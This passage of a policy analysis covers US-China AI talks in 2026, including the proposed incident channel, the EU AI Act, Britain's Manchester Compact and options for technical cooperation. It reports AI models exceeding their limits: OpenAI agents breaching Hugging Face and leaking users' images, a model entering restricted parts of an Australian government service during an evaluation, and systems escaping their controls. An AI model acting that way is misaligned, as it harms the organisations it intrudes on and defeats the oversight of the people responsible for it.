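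The 2026 delegations were better matched than those at Geneva in one respect. Bessent and He have comparable jobs, are close to their leaders, and can offer one thing in exchange for another. But official reports name only economic officials as delegates. AI specialists may have attended in support, though neither government has said so. The public evidence suggests that neither side gave AI experts a leading role. This ended the imbalance in expertise, but it suits an agreement to set up a phone line better than a discussion of how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

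Discussing AI alongside tariffs is risky because Chinese negotiators can more easily ask for chips in return for safety commitments. Singer thinks the US should refuse that bargain, as it did in 2024. But trade negotiations are among the few channels that both governments have kept open through every dispute, and a separate AI forum might not survive the next one.

The two sides now have different things to discuss. Singer points out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found similar to his company's. Before the September talks, Singer also told ThePrint that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. This is a reasonable worry, since the models that broke into other organisations' systems over the summer were American.

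### The September texts

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its list of results late on the last evening, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
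| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated the wording. The main difference is the name of the technology. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Beijing kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *Urgent* (2026). Four days after the visit, Trump signed an executive order to replace the older term, according to the White House's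 *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The name matters little while the two governments are only exchanging views. It would matter more in a binding text, where a reader could take "SI incident" to cover only superintelligence in the usual sense. If the US government agreed to limit superintelligence in Sanders's sense, the negotiators would need another word for it.

The dates also differ slightly, since only the American wording allowed the next exchange to happen before November. Neither passage sets a limit on what anyone may build, a test that a model must pass or a red line.

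The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page account gave few details. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make the relationship's stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

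Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, immediately wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

### The incident channel

In September the two governments agreed to establish the channel, but they have not published how it will work or announced that it is open. Some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", which overstates what the governments have announced.

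Nobody has said what would trigger an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The proposal that the Americans took to New York comes closest to setting a threshold, with alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. China has not publicly accepted this definition, and each government would presumably decide for itself which incidents qualify.

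Bessent has been a little clearer about who sends the alert. In November he said the line would let each government warn the other quickly when its own models were involved in something serious. This seems to make the country where the model was made responsible for the warning. That works for a system that escapes from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, but less well for an open-weight model that a Chinese company published and a criminal gang in a third country is running. China could say the model is no longer its own, and it may not know what the gang is doing.

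No public statement identifies the office that would receive an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Staffing matters because a warning about a fast-moving cyberattack is of little use to a trade official who has to find someone who can interpret it. The recipient also has to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a line for such calls.

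The least defined part of the plan is what a government must do when it receives a warning. It might have to acknowledge the warning, search its own networks, keep the information secret, or hold off from retaliating while the facts are unclear, or it might have to do none of these.

A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a better model than the red telephone because it specified when each government had to contact the other and what else it had to do. In a few sentences, it required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version would be harder to write, because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable, while an AI system that has escaped its controls can look like an ordinary hacker.

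Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one country could misread a technical failure as an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could delay even that.

### Two incidents that the channel might have covered

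The channel did not yet exist in July 2026, when OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, but the breach shows how much the missing details matter.

The US government might have decided that it had nothing to report, because an American company's models had attacked another company based in America and no government's systems were known to be involved. The Chinese government might have disagreed, because Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face and anyone who tampered with the files could reach users worldwide. A threshold that lets the reporting government define "national security" does not resolve this disagreement.

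The warning would also have been late, because OpenAI was slow to notice the breach. The company would then have had to tell a federal agency, which would have had to decide whether to tell China. The facts were still coming out two months later, when Fortune reported that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. An official who sent the alert immediately could have said little more than "this is ours, and it is not deliberate", but waiting for all the facts would have delayed it until the autumn.

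Even a brief message between the two governments could help keep an unintended intrusion by an AI model from being mistaken for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics that were closed to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's database instead, investigators there would have traced the intrusion to an American company and might well have concluded that it was espionage. A quick message from the US government could have slowed them down, but they might not have believed it, since a government caught spying would have every reason to send the same message.

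Either government may hesitate to use the line, because sending an honest alert means telling a rival that a leading laboratory has lost control of a model, roughly what that model can do, and perhaps which defences it got past. If the rival then uses the information for propaganda or for an attack of its own, the government that sent the alert won't send another. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, expected only limited results from the talks, but told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Europe and Australia would get no warning from such a channel.

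### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

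China's public summary of the dialogue mentions only risks and benefits, not testing before release. Chinese officials have not publicly accepted Bessent's agenda, though they may have done so privately.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

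Bessent's wording shifted as he spoke, according to the quotations in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He began with a human role in "any military decisions that SI makes", then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". The first version would require a human role when a drone chooses which truck to hit, while the last would let the drone choose as long as a person had ordered the campaign. Both armed forces could probably comply with the last version without changing anything they do, whereas the first would restrict weapons that many countries are developing.

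The Chinese side does not appear to have confirmed any of the three. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, in which Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism agreed by the leaders. A general principle about military decisions might not count as a mechanism, so the ministry may still have included the undertaking, but no Chinese statement of it seems to have appeared elsewhere.

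Bessent may still be right, since the commitment he described fits Xi's language about human control and extends what Xi accepted in Lima. But both governments published the 2024 commitment, so either could cite it against the other. Only the US has announced the new one, so China could more easily back out. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither country has explained how the new commitment would work.

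Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. They repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists other commitments on fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the reach of international courts, but none on AI. The three leaders apparently missed a chance to bring Russia into the Lima statement.

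### Trump on global rules, Xi on human control

In Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. He had been harsher in September, when he called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the AI race. Around the same time, Chinese state media were accusing Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted stricter regulation, of "fearmongering" to help the United States win it.

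Xi has been more consistent than Trump. In July he asked for shared governance rules and technical standards. During the September visit he made a more limited proposal, that the two countries continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of the danger with Xi's insistence on human control.

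The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Trump objects to rules that many countries write together, but he has agreed to two arrangements with China alone, the dialogue and the channel. Xi could also have expressed Bessent's wish to keep human judgement "firmly in command". "Human control" is easy to agree on because neither leader has said what a company or an army would have to stop doing to preserve it.

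The two governments differ mainly over enforceable limits and who sets them. After the September summit, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Xi's government talks about common rules but has not offered to hold back a Chinese model in exchange for American restraint. The country that is behind also gives up less by calling for rules, since rules would slow the leader first. Trump's position is the more immediate obstacle to a three-way agreement, because it leaves room for a deal with Beijing but very little for Brussels.

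### The round due in November

There is no public evidence that the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. No report of a session, no list of delegates and no statement of results seems to have appeared between then and 6 December.

The governments may count the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI there. But their conversation is a poor substitute for the session Bessent had outlined, in which specialists would compare how they test models before release. Officials could also have held that session without announcing it. If they did not, the dialogue missed its first deadline within ten weeks of its creation. Trump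 and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

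## Europe's role and the international forums

Europe has not been part of the American-Chinese talks on AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have proposed including it. But the European Union has a law that applies to both American and Chinese frontier developers, and the EU belongs to most of the forums where all three could meet. Britain is pursuing its own plan.

### The reach of the AI Act

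Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to document how they built it, give information about it to businesses that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators.

Developers of models above the Act's 10^25 threshold have heavier duties. They must notify the European Commission, test the models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

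A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still persuade the Commission that they comply with the Act in some other way.

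The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can send the Article 91 requests for information, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would have little trouble collecting from an American company with offices in Dublin, but much more with a Chinese developer that has no European business and publishes its models for anyone to download. Regulators could still act against European companies that build products on those models.

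The Act's largest gap concerns models that are not on the market. It exempts military and national-security uses, as well as research and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory in California or Hangzhou could train a system far more capable than today's and use it only to design the next one, and it would have no obligations under the Act for that system until it offered it to Europeans.

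In 2026 the Union postponed some of the Act's rules through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. It kept the duties on general-purpose models and the earlier bans on practices such as social scoring.

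The postponed rules cover uses such as recruitment software, so they matter little to an agreement on the extreme risks that worry Sanders and the Chinese scientists. Washington and Beijing may still conclude from the delay that Europe gives way under pressure. Some of that pressure came from within Europe. In July 2025 the heads of ASML, Airbus and the French AI company Mistral were among more than 40 executives who asked for a two-year pause.

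### Chip machines and dependence

Chip factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States rely on ASML's engineers and spare parts to keep its machines running, so the company still has influence over chipmaking after it sells a machine. In principle, the Dutch government could make a sale conditional on limits to AI.

So far Washington has decided how to use this leverage. According to Asia Times, the United States barred ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China in 2019 and extended the restrictions to high-end machines of an older type in 2023. The Netherlands issues the export licences, but the machines contain American components, which gives the United States some legal control over their sale. Using the same leverage against the United States would be far riskier for countries that depend on American parts and defence. It would also work slowly, since the chips already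 in data centres would keep running.

Europe's own AI industry is weak. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, described Europe as "far behind" the United States and China in developing AI in a blueprint he gave to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen on 30 November. He had planned a conventional report for March 2027 but decided that the technology was moving too fast to wait. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), he gave Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI, where he thinks it can still lead. Europe has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power, and Snabe wants 15% by 2030. He also recommends a European chip-design house and European models for research and cybersecurity.

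Even that target would leave Europe dependent on American suppliers for years. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly 70% of the European cloud market in 2025. If the Commission ordered a leading American model off the market, European companies and public services that had built on it would suffer first. The developer might also leave before being ordered to. Meta similarly withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the Union in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation.

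### Official exchanges with Washington and Beijing

Under Biden, the EU and the United States discussed AI through the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and senior officials. In December 2022 they agreed on a joint roadmap for ways to measure AI risk. At the council's last meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, they promised regular talks between the EU's AI Office and the American safety institute. The council does not appear to have met since Trump returned to office.

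The Trump administration has treated European regulation mainly as a trade problem. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In the trade framework of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The framework aligned Europe with Washington on chips but gave it no say in the American position toward China on AI safety.

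Europe's exchanges with China on AI have been more limited. European and Chinese officials discussed AI at their High-level Digital Dialogue in Beijing in September 2023, alongside data flows and the safety of products sold online. When EU leaders went to Beijing for a summit in July 2025, the only joint statement was on climate change. France went further on its own in May 2024, when Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping issued a declaration on AI and global governance that welcomed China's participation in the coming Paris summit. As of late 2026, the EU and China do not seem to have held a dialogue devoted to frontier AI, and European officials have no regular meeting where they can ask Chinese regulators questions such as how they would handle an escaped model.

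### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became British prime minister in July 2026, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

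He gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, before a committee of senior members of parliament. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
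- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham acted on advice from the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models. In a letter he had asked it to publish, the institute warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

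The guardrails are milder than the warning. None commits a government to stop a company that cannot show it has control, and none covers self-improvement, the institute's main worry. Xi and Trump could both endorse the guardrail on human control without changing any rules. Washington and Beijing would have to concede the most on independent checks, because outsiders would need to see what the companies are doing.

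Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its institute tests models with the companies' consent. Trump may therefore find it easier to listen to Burnham than to anyone from Brussels, because Burnham isn't asking America to copy a British law. But Burnham is also asking others for openness and independent checks that Britain itself does not require of developers.

Burnham's credentials as an honest broker are mixed. Britain included China in the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, has one of the strongest government teams for testing models, and now offers that team's expertise to other countries. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, but the government's account mentions no call to a Chinese developer. Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, and Beijing is unlikely to regard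 it as neutral.

Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, and the institute is to publish details of new international standards before this month's summit in Miami. His urgency followed a cyberattack the week before, which had forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline and which he said AI had probably assisted.

### Where all three can meet

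The forums differ considerably in membership and in what they produce. Few can create obligations, and none has yet set a binding limit on frontier AI.

| Forum | Members | Output | Legal force | Who stayed out or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Vary with the host: 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley, more than 80 countries at New Delhi | Declarations, and company promises at Seoul | None | China did not sign at Seoul; the US and Britain refused at Paris |
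| Network of safety institutes | Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US | Joint tests and shared methods | None | China is not a member |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving as individuals | Reports on the evidence | None | The US voted against the panel's appointment |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Annual discussion and a summary by the chairs | None | The US rejects a UN lead on AI |
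| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Carolina Principles | None | The US did not invite South Africa in 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Training, joint projects and support for the UN | A treaty, without limits on frontier models | The US, Britain and every EU country |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the US, Canada and Japan | Duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify | China has not signed; the US has not ratified |

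The Bletchley Park summit is still the closest thing to a three-way meeting on extreme risk. A Chinese vice minister joined American and EU leaders there, The Japan Times reported at the time. But China took no part in the second day's arrangement for governments and companies to test new models together.

After that, the subject widened and the signatories changed. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, a more specific commitment than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. China attended but did not sign. At Paris in February 2025, China and the EU signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the statement was not clear enough on global governance and did too little on national security. China, the EU, the United States and Britain all signed the New Delhi declaration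 in February 2026, which dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits and contained only voluntary undertakings. Governments have been most willing to sign texts that committed them to little. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

The network of safety institutes does more technical work. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since run joint tests to see whether different teams get the same results from the same model. The EU takes part through its AI Office. At the end of 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The change was in line with the Trump administration's preference for talking about standards and innovation.

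China's absence is the network's main weakness as a basis for an agreement. If Chinese and Western laboratories measure dangerous capabilities differently, neither side can interpret the other's results. Even if China does not join, the network could publish its test methods and invite the Shanghai AI Laboratory to try them on the laboratory's own models. This would not require giving anyone access to secret systems.

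The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. The panel reviews the evidence, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, but may not prescribe policy. Its mandate excludes military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and America's European allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

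The panel can work despite American opposition, but that opposition makes Congress and the White House less likely to act on its findings. The panel also cannot compel companies to reveal anything. Because its experts do not speak for their governments, however, it can maintain a shared account of the risks when official talks stop.

### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

The G20 includes all three parties and Britain, and its leaders meet every year. Its ministers met in North Carolina under the American presidency and agreed a set of guidelines on 2 September 2026. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that all the G20 nations had endorsed them, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). He presumably meant all those present, since Washington had said it would not invite South Africa to G20 meetings during its presidency.

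In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers agreed to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", to reserve new rules for problems that existing law cannot handle, and to consider what would be lost by delaying a technology when they regulate it. They also agreed to "preserve national sovereignty" and to promote voluntary international cooperation. The Star reported that the guidelines call on governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such instruction and does not use the words "artificial intelligence".

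These principles favour the American approach, but the EU could endorse them without repealing any part of the AI Act, because ministers also agreed to apply them flexibly and to respect each member's legal framework. China could endorse them for the same reason. The principles provide almost no basis for limits on frontier AI, because they set no threshold, do not require incident reporting, and do not mention loss of control.

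Burnham will inherit this text. He may be able to use the clause that allows new regulation for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". An AI that designs its own successor is a good candidate, since no ministry of health or transport has rules for it. Anyone who wants to refuse him can cite the clause on sovereignty.

The G20 summit in Miami will probably do little to prepare for an agreement on AI safety. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, quotes two delegation members who took part in drafting talks in Washington at the end of June. They said the Americans wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade", and one thought the hosts saw the summit as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump and Xi. Both sources were anonymous and had reason to be annoyed. Still,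 the agenda they described leaves out AI safety, and if the hosts mainly want a meeting with Xi, they will not put much effort into a joint G20 text.

### China's institutions and their rivals

China says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) sets out the fullest version of that idea. A group led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge wrote the paper, with contributors from Tencent, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Western universities. It proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly that would set standards and have some power to oversee how countries carry them out. International conventions would gradually add obligations for member states. Experts would handle routine risks, and the most serious would go to senior government leaders.

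The group wants countries to agree in advance on how, in an emergency, they could jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. This is much stronger than anything Xi has offered. The proposal borrows early notification and verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency, scientific assessment from the climate panel, and emergency procedures from the World Health Organization. The group also criticises export controls and complains that only a few countries take part in joint assessments of frontier risks, which is a fair description of the safety institutes' network.

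A UN platform of this kind would have the widest possible membership, which would give it legitimacy but also make it slow. Some 190 governments would have a say over a technology that companies in two countries dominate, and one of those two governments objects to the whole idea. The group's recommendations also do not bind China.

The organization Beijing has actually set up is more modest. On 16 July 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and representatives of the other founding countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 founders, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, and says the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended. The treaty's stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". By November WAICO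 had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the treaty, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to train people and share technology with developing countries, to match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and to support the UN. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members as of the summer, with only Belarus, Serbia and Georgia under Europe. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, repeats a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's population, but the share is closer to two-fifths, much of it in China.

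The practical concern for European companies is technical standards. Most WAICO members have little AI industry, and SESEC considers it an open question whether they will adopt Chinese standards by default. Frontier risk is a smaller part of WAICO's work, and the United States, which has the strongest models, is not a member. But WAICO's council can admit any state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer, so the EU could attend without joining. That would cost little and give Europe regular contact with Chinese AI officials.

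The United States prefers agreements with partners it chooses. It talks to China bilaterally about AI incidents, and to friendly countries about supply chains. In November it and nine other members of Pax Silica, an American-led group, signed a declaration on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and secure supply chains. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily responded with *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). A small group can act faster than the UN, and a deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers, but neither arrangement gives other countries a say in risks that would affect them too.

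The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and requires countries to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the Biden administration signed it at once. In June 2025, the European Commission asked the member states to conclude the treaty on the EU's behalf, and its *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) accompanied the request.

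Countries outside Europe can join the convention, but it is poorly suited to a deal with Beijing. China's government, which censors chatbots to protect one-party rule, will not accept duties to protect democracy from AI. The convention also exempts national security, sets no limit on what anyone may build, and lets each country largely decide how to regulate private companies.

### Broker, latecomer or regulator

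The EU is badly placed to broker an agreement. A broker needs both sides to want its help, and Trump and Xi already speak directly. The US sees the EU as a regulator that burdens American companies, while China has watched the Netherlands, an EU member, enforce restrictions that the US wanted. Britain has a somewhat better chance of brokering agreement on technical questions, such as what a dangerous-capability test should measure, because its institute has expertise that the US and China lack a neutral way of sharing. Burnham would improve his chances if he used the compact to settle those details and left the politics to Trump and Xi.

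Europe could more plausibly join later, as more than a hundred countries did with the nuclear test ban of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which was included because it had the bomb, negotiated that treaty among themselves. But France and China, which had not shaped the terms, refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. An American-Chinese agreement on AI could likewise ignore what Europeans care about, and Mistral or a future European laboratory might then stay outside its limits.

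How early Europe joins the talks depends on what the agreement covers. The United States and China can run an incident channel without Europe, and could quickly add a European contact point later. If the agreement relied on chip controls, the EU could ask from the start for something in return for Dutch cooperation.

For now, Europe is most useful as a regulator. If the US and China agreed on common tests for frontier models, the Commission could recognise them as a way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that wanted European customers would then have a commercial reason to meet a political commitment, even if the US Senate never voted on it. This would work only for models that companies want to sell in Europe, and only if the Commission were prepared for Europe to go without one of them.

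## What an agreement could contain

Proposals for an agreement on AI range from regular meetings between engineers to a treaty that would stop anyone from training a more capable general-purpose model. The meetings would require little from a government beyond some of its experts' time. The treaty would put American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres and could hold back, perhaps for decades, a technology that both countries are relying on for much of their economic growth.

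### An exchange of technical practice

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, want the US-China dialogue to remain an exchange between specialists. Experts from government agencies would meet often and show each other how they test models and reduce the dangers they find. The agenda would be limited to cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors such as defective code that could cause a disaster in a critical system. It would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to give up open-weight models.

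Each government would adopt the precautions it finds useful, whatever the other decides, and neither would promise anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the same way. In their view, Biden and Xi both already wanted humans to control the decision to use the weapons, and their officials negotiated only when and how to announce this.

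Sheehan's institution, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), expects engagement to make systems safer in both countries and give each a better idea of what precautions the other takes. That knowledge could also ease the pressure to race a little, since a developer that assumes its rival does no testing has an excuse to skip tests too.

The exchange would work best on dangers that a government wants to fix anyway. A Chinese regulator who learns a better way to test whether a model helps people make pathogens would benefit from using it, even if the Americans do not. But when a precaution would make a country fall behind in AI, each side might take it only if the other does, and MacCarthy and Schonander rule out that kind of bargain. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official they disagree with, wants the talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American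 capabilities.

### Joint research and "safe zones"

Joint research reveals more than an exchange of views does, because the partners see each other's tools and sometimes each other's models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks for a government that takes part. The research could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about weapons or infrastructure. A partner could also use its access for sabotage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

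Safety research often improves capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, made chatbots safer and much more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers see the best it can do, and some developers now build the same instruction into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation. Verification means methods for proving a claim about a system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. These methods mostly confirm what the system's owner already knows, so they seldom make a model better. A partner might plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance, but developers of the methods could guard against this by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults. Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI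 incident or a standard for protecting models from theft. They mostly record what both sides already know, and the main danger is that countries will write them to favour their own companies.

Shared infrastructure and shared tests are riskier. Someone could use a joint computing cluster meant for safety experiments to build a harmful system. To test whether a model could attack a power grid, the partners might have to discuss the grid's weaknesses. A precise measure of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a target. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk.

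This ranking covers only the risks, because Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits to later work. The easiest areas may not be the most valuable. A good test of whether a model can help someone make bioweapons is probably worth more than an agreed glossary. The United States shared valuable safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was ahead but still gained from sharing them, because the locks made an accidental war less likely. Those early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, but AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the models they protect.

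Xue Lan's "safe zones" would cover several of these areas at once. According to I-AIIG, he also wants the two countries to agree on protocols that let their systems work together, and to help developing countries gain access to AI. He has not said where a zone would end or who could enter it. It might have to be a legal zone more than a physical one. American law can treat telling a foreign national about controlled technology as an export, so a researcher in California may need a licence to explain such technology to a colleague from Beijing. The two governments could publish a list of safety topics and institutions exempt from such rules, and promise visas to the people involved. Recognising each other's standards would be harder, since Chinese safety assessments also cover political content.

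### The Beijing red lines

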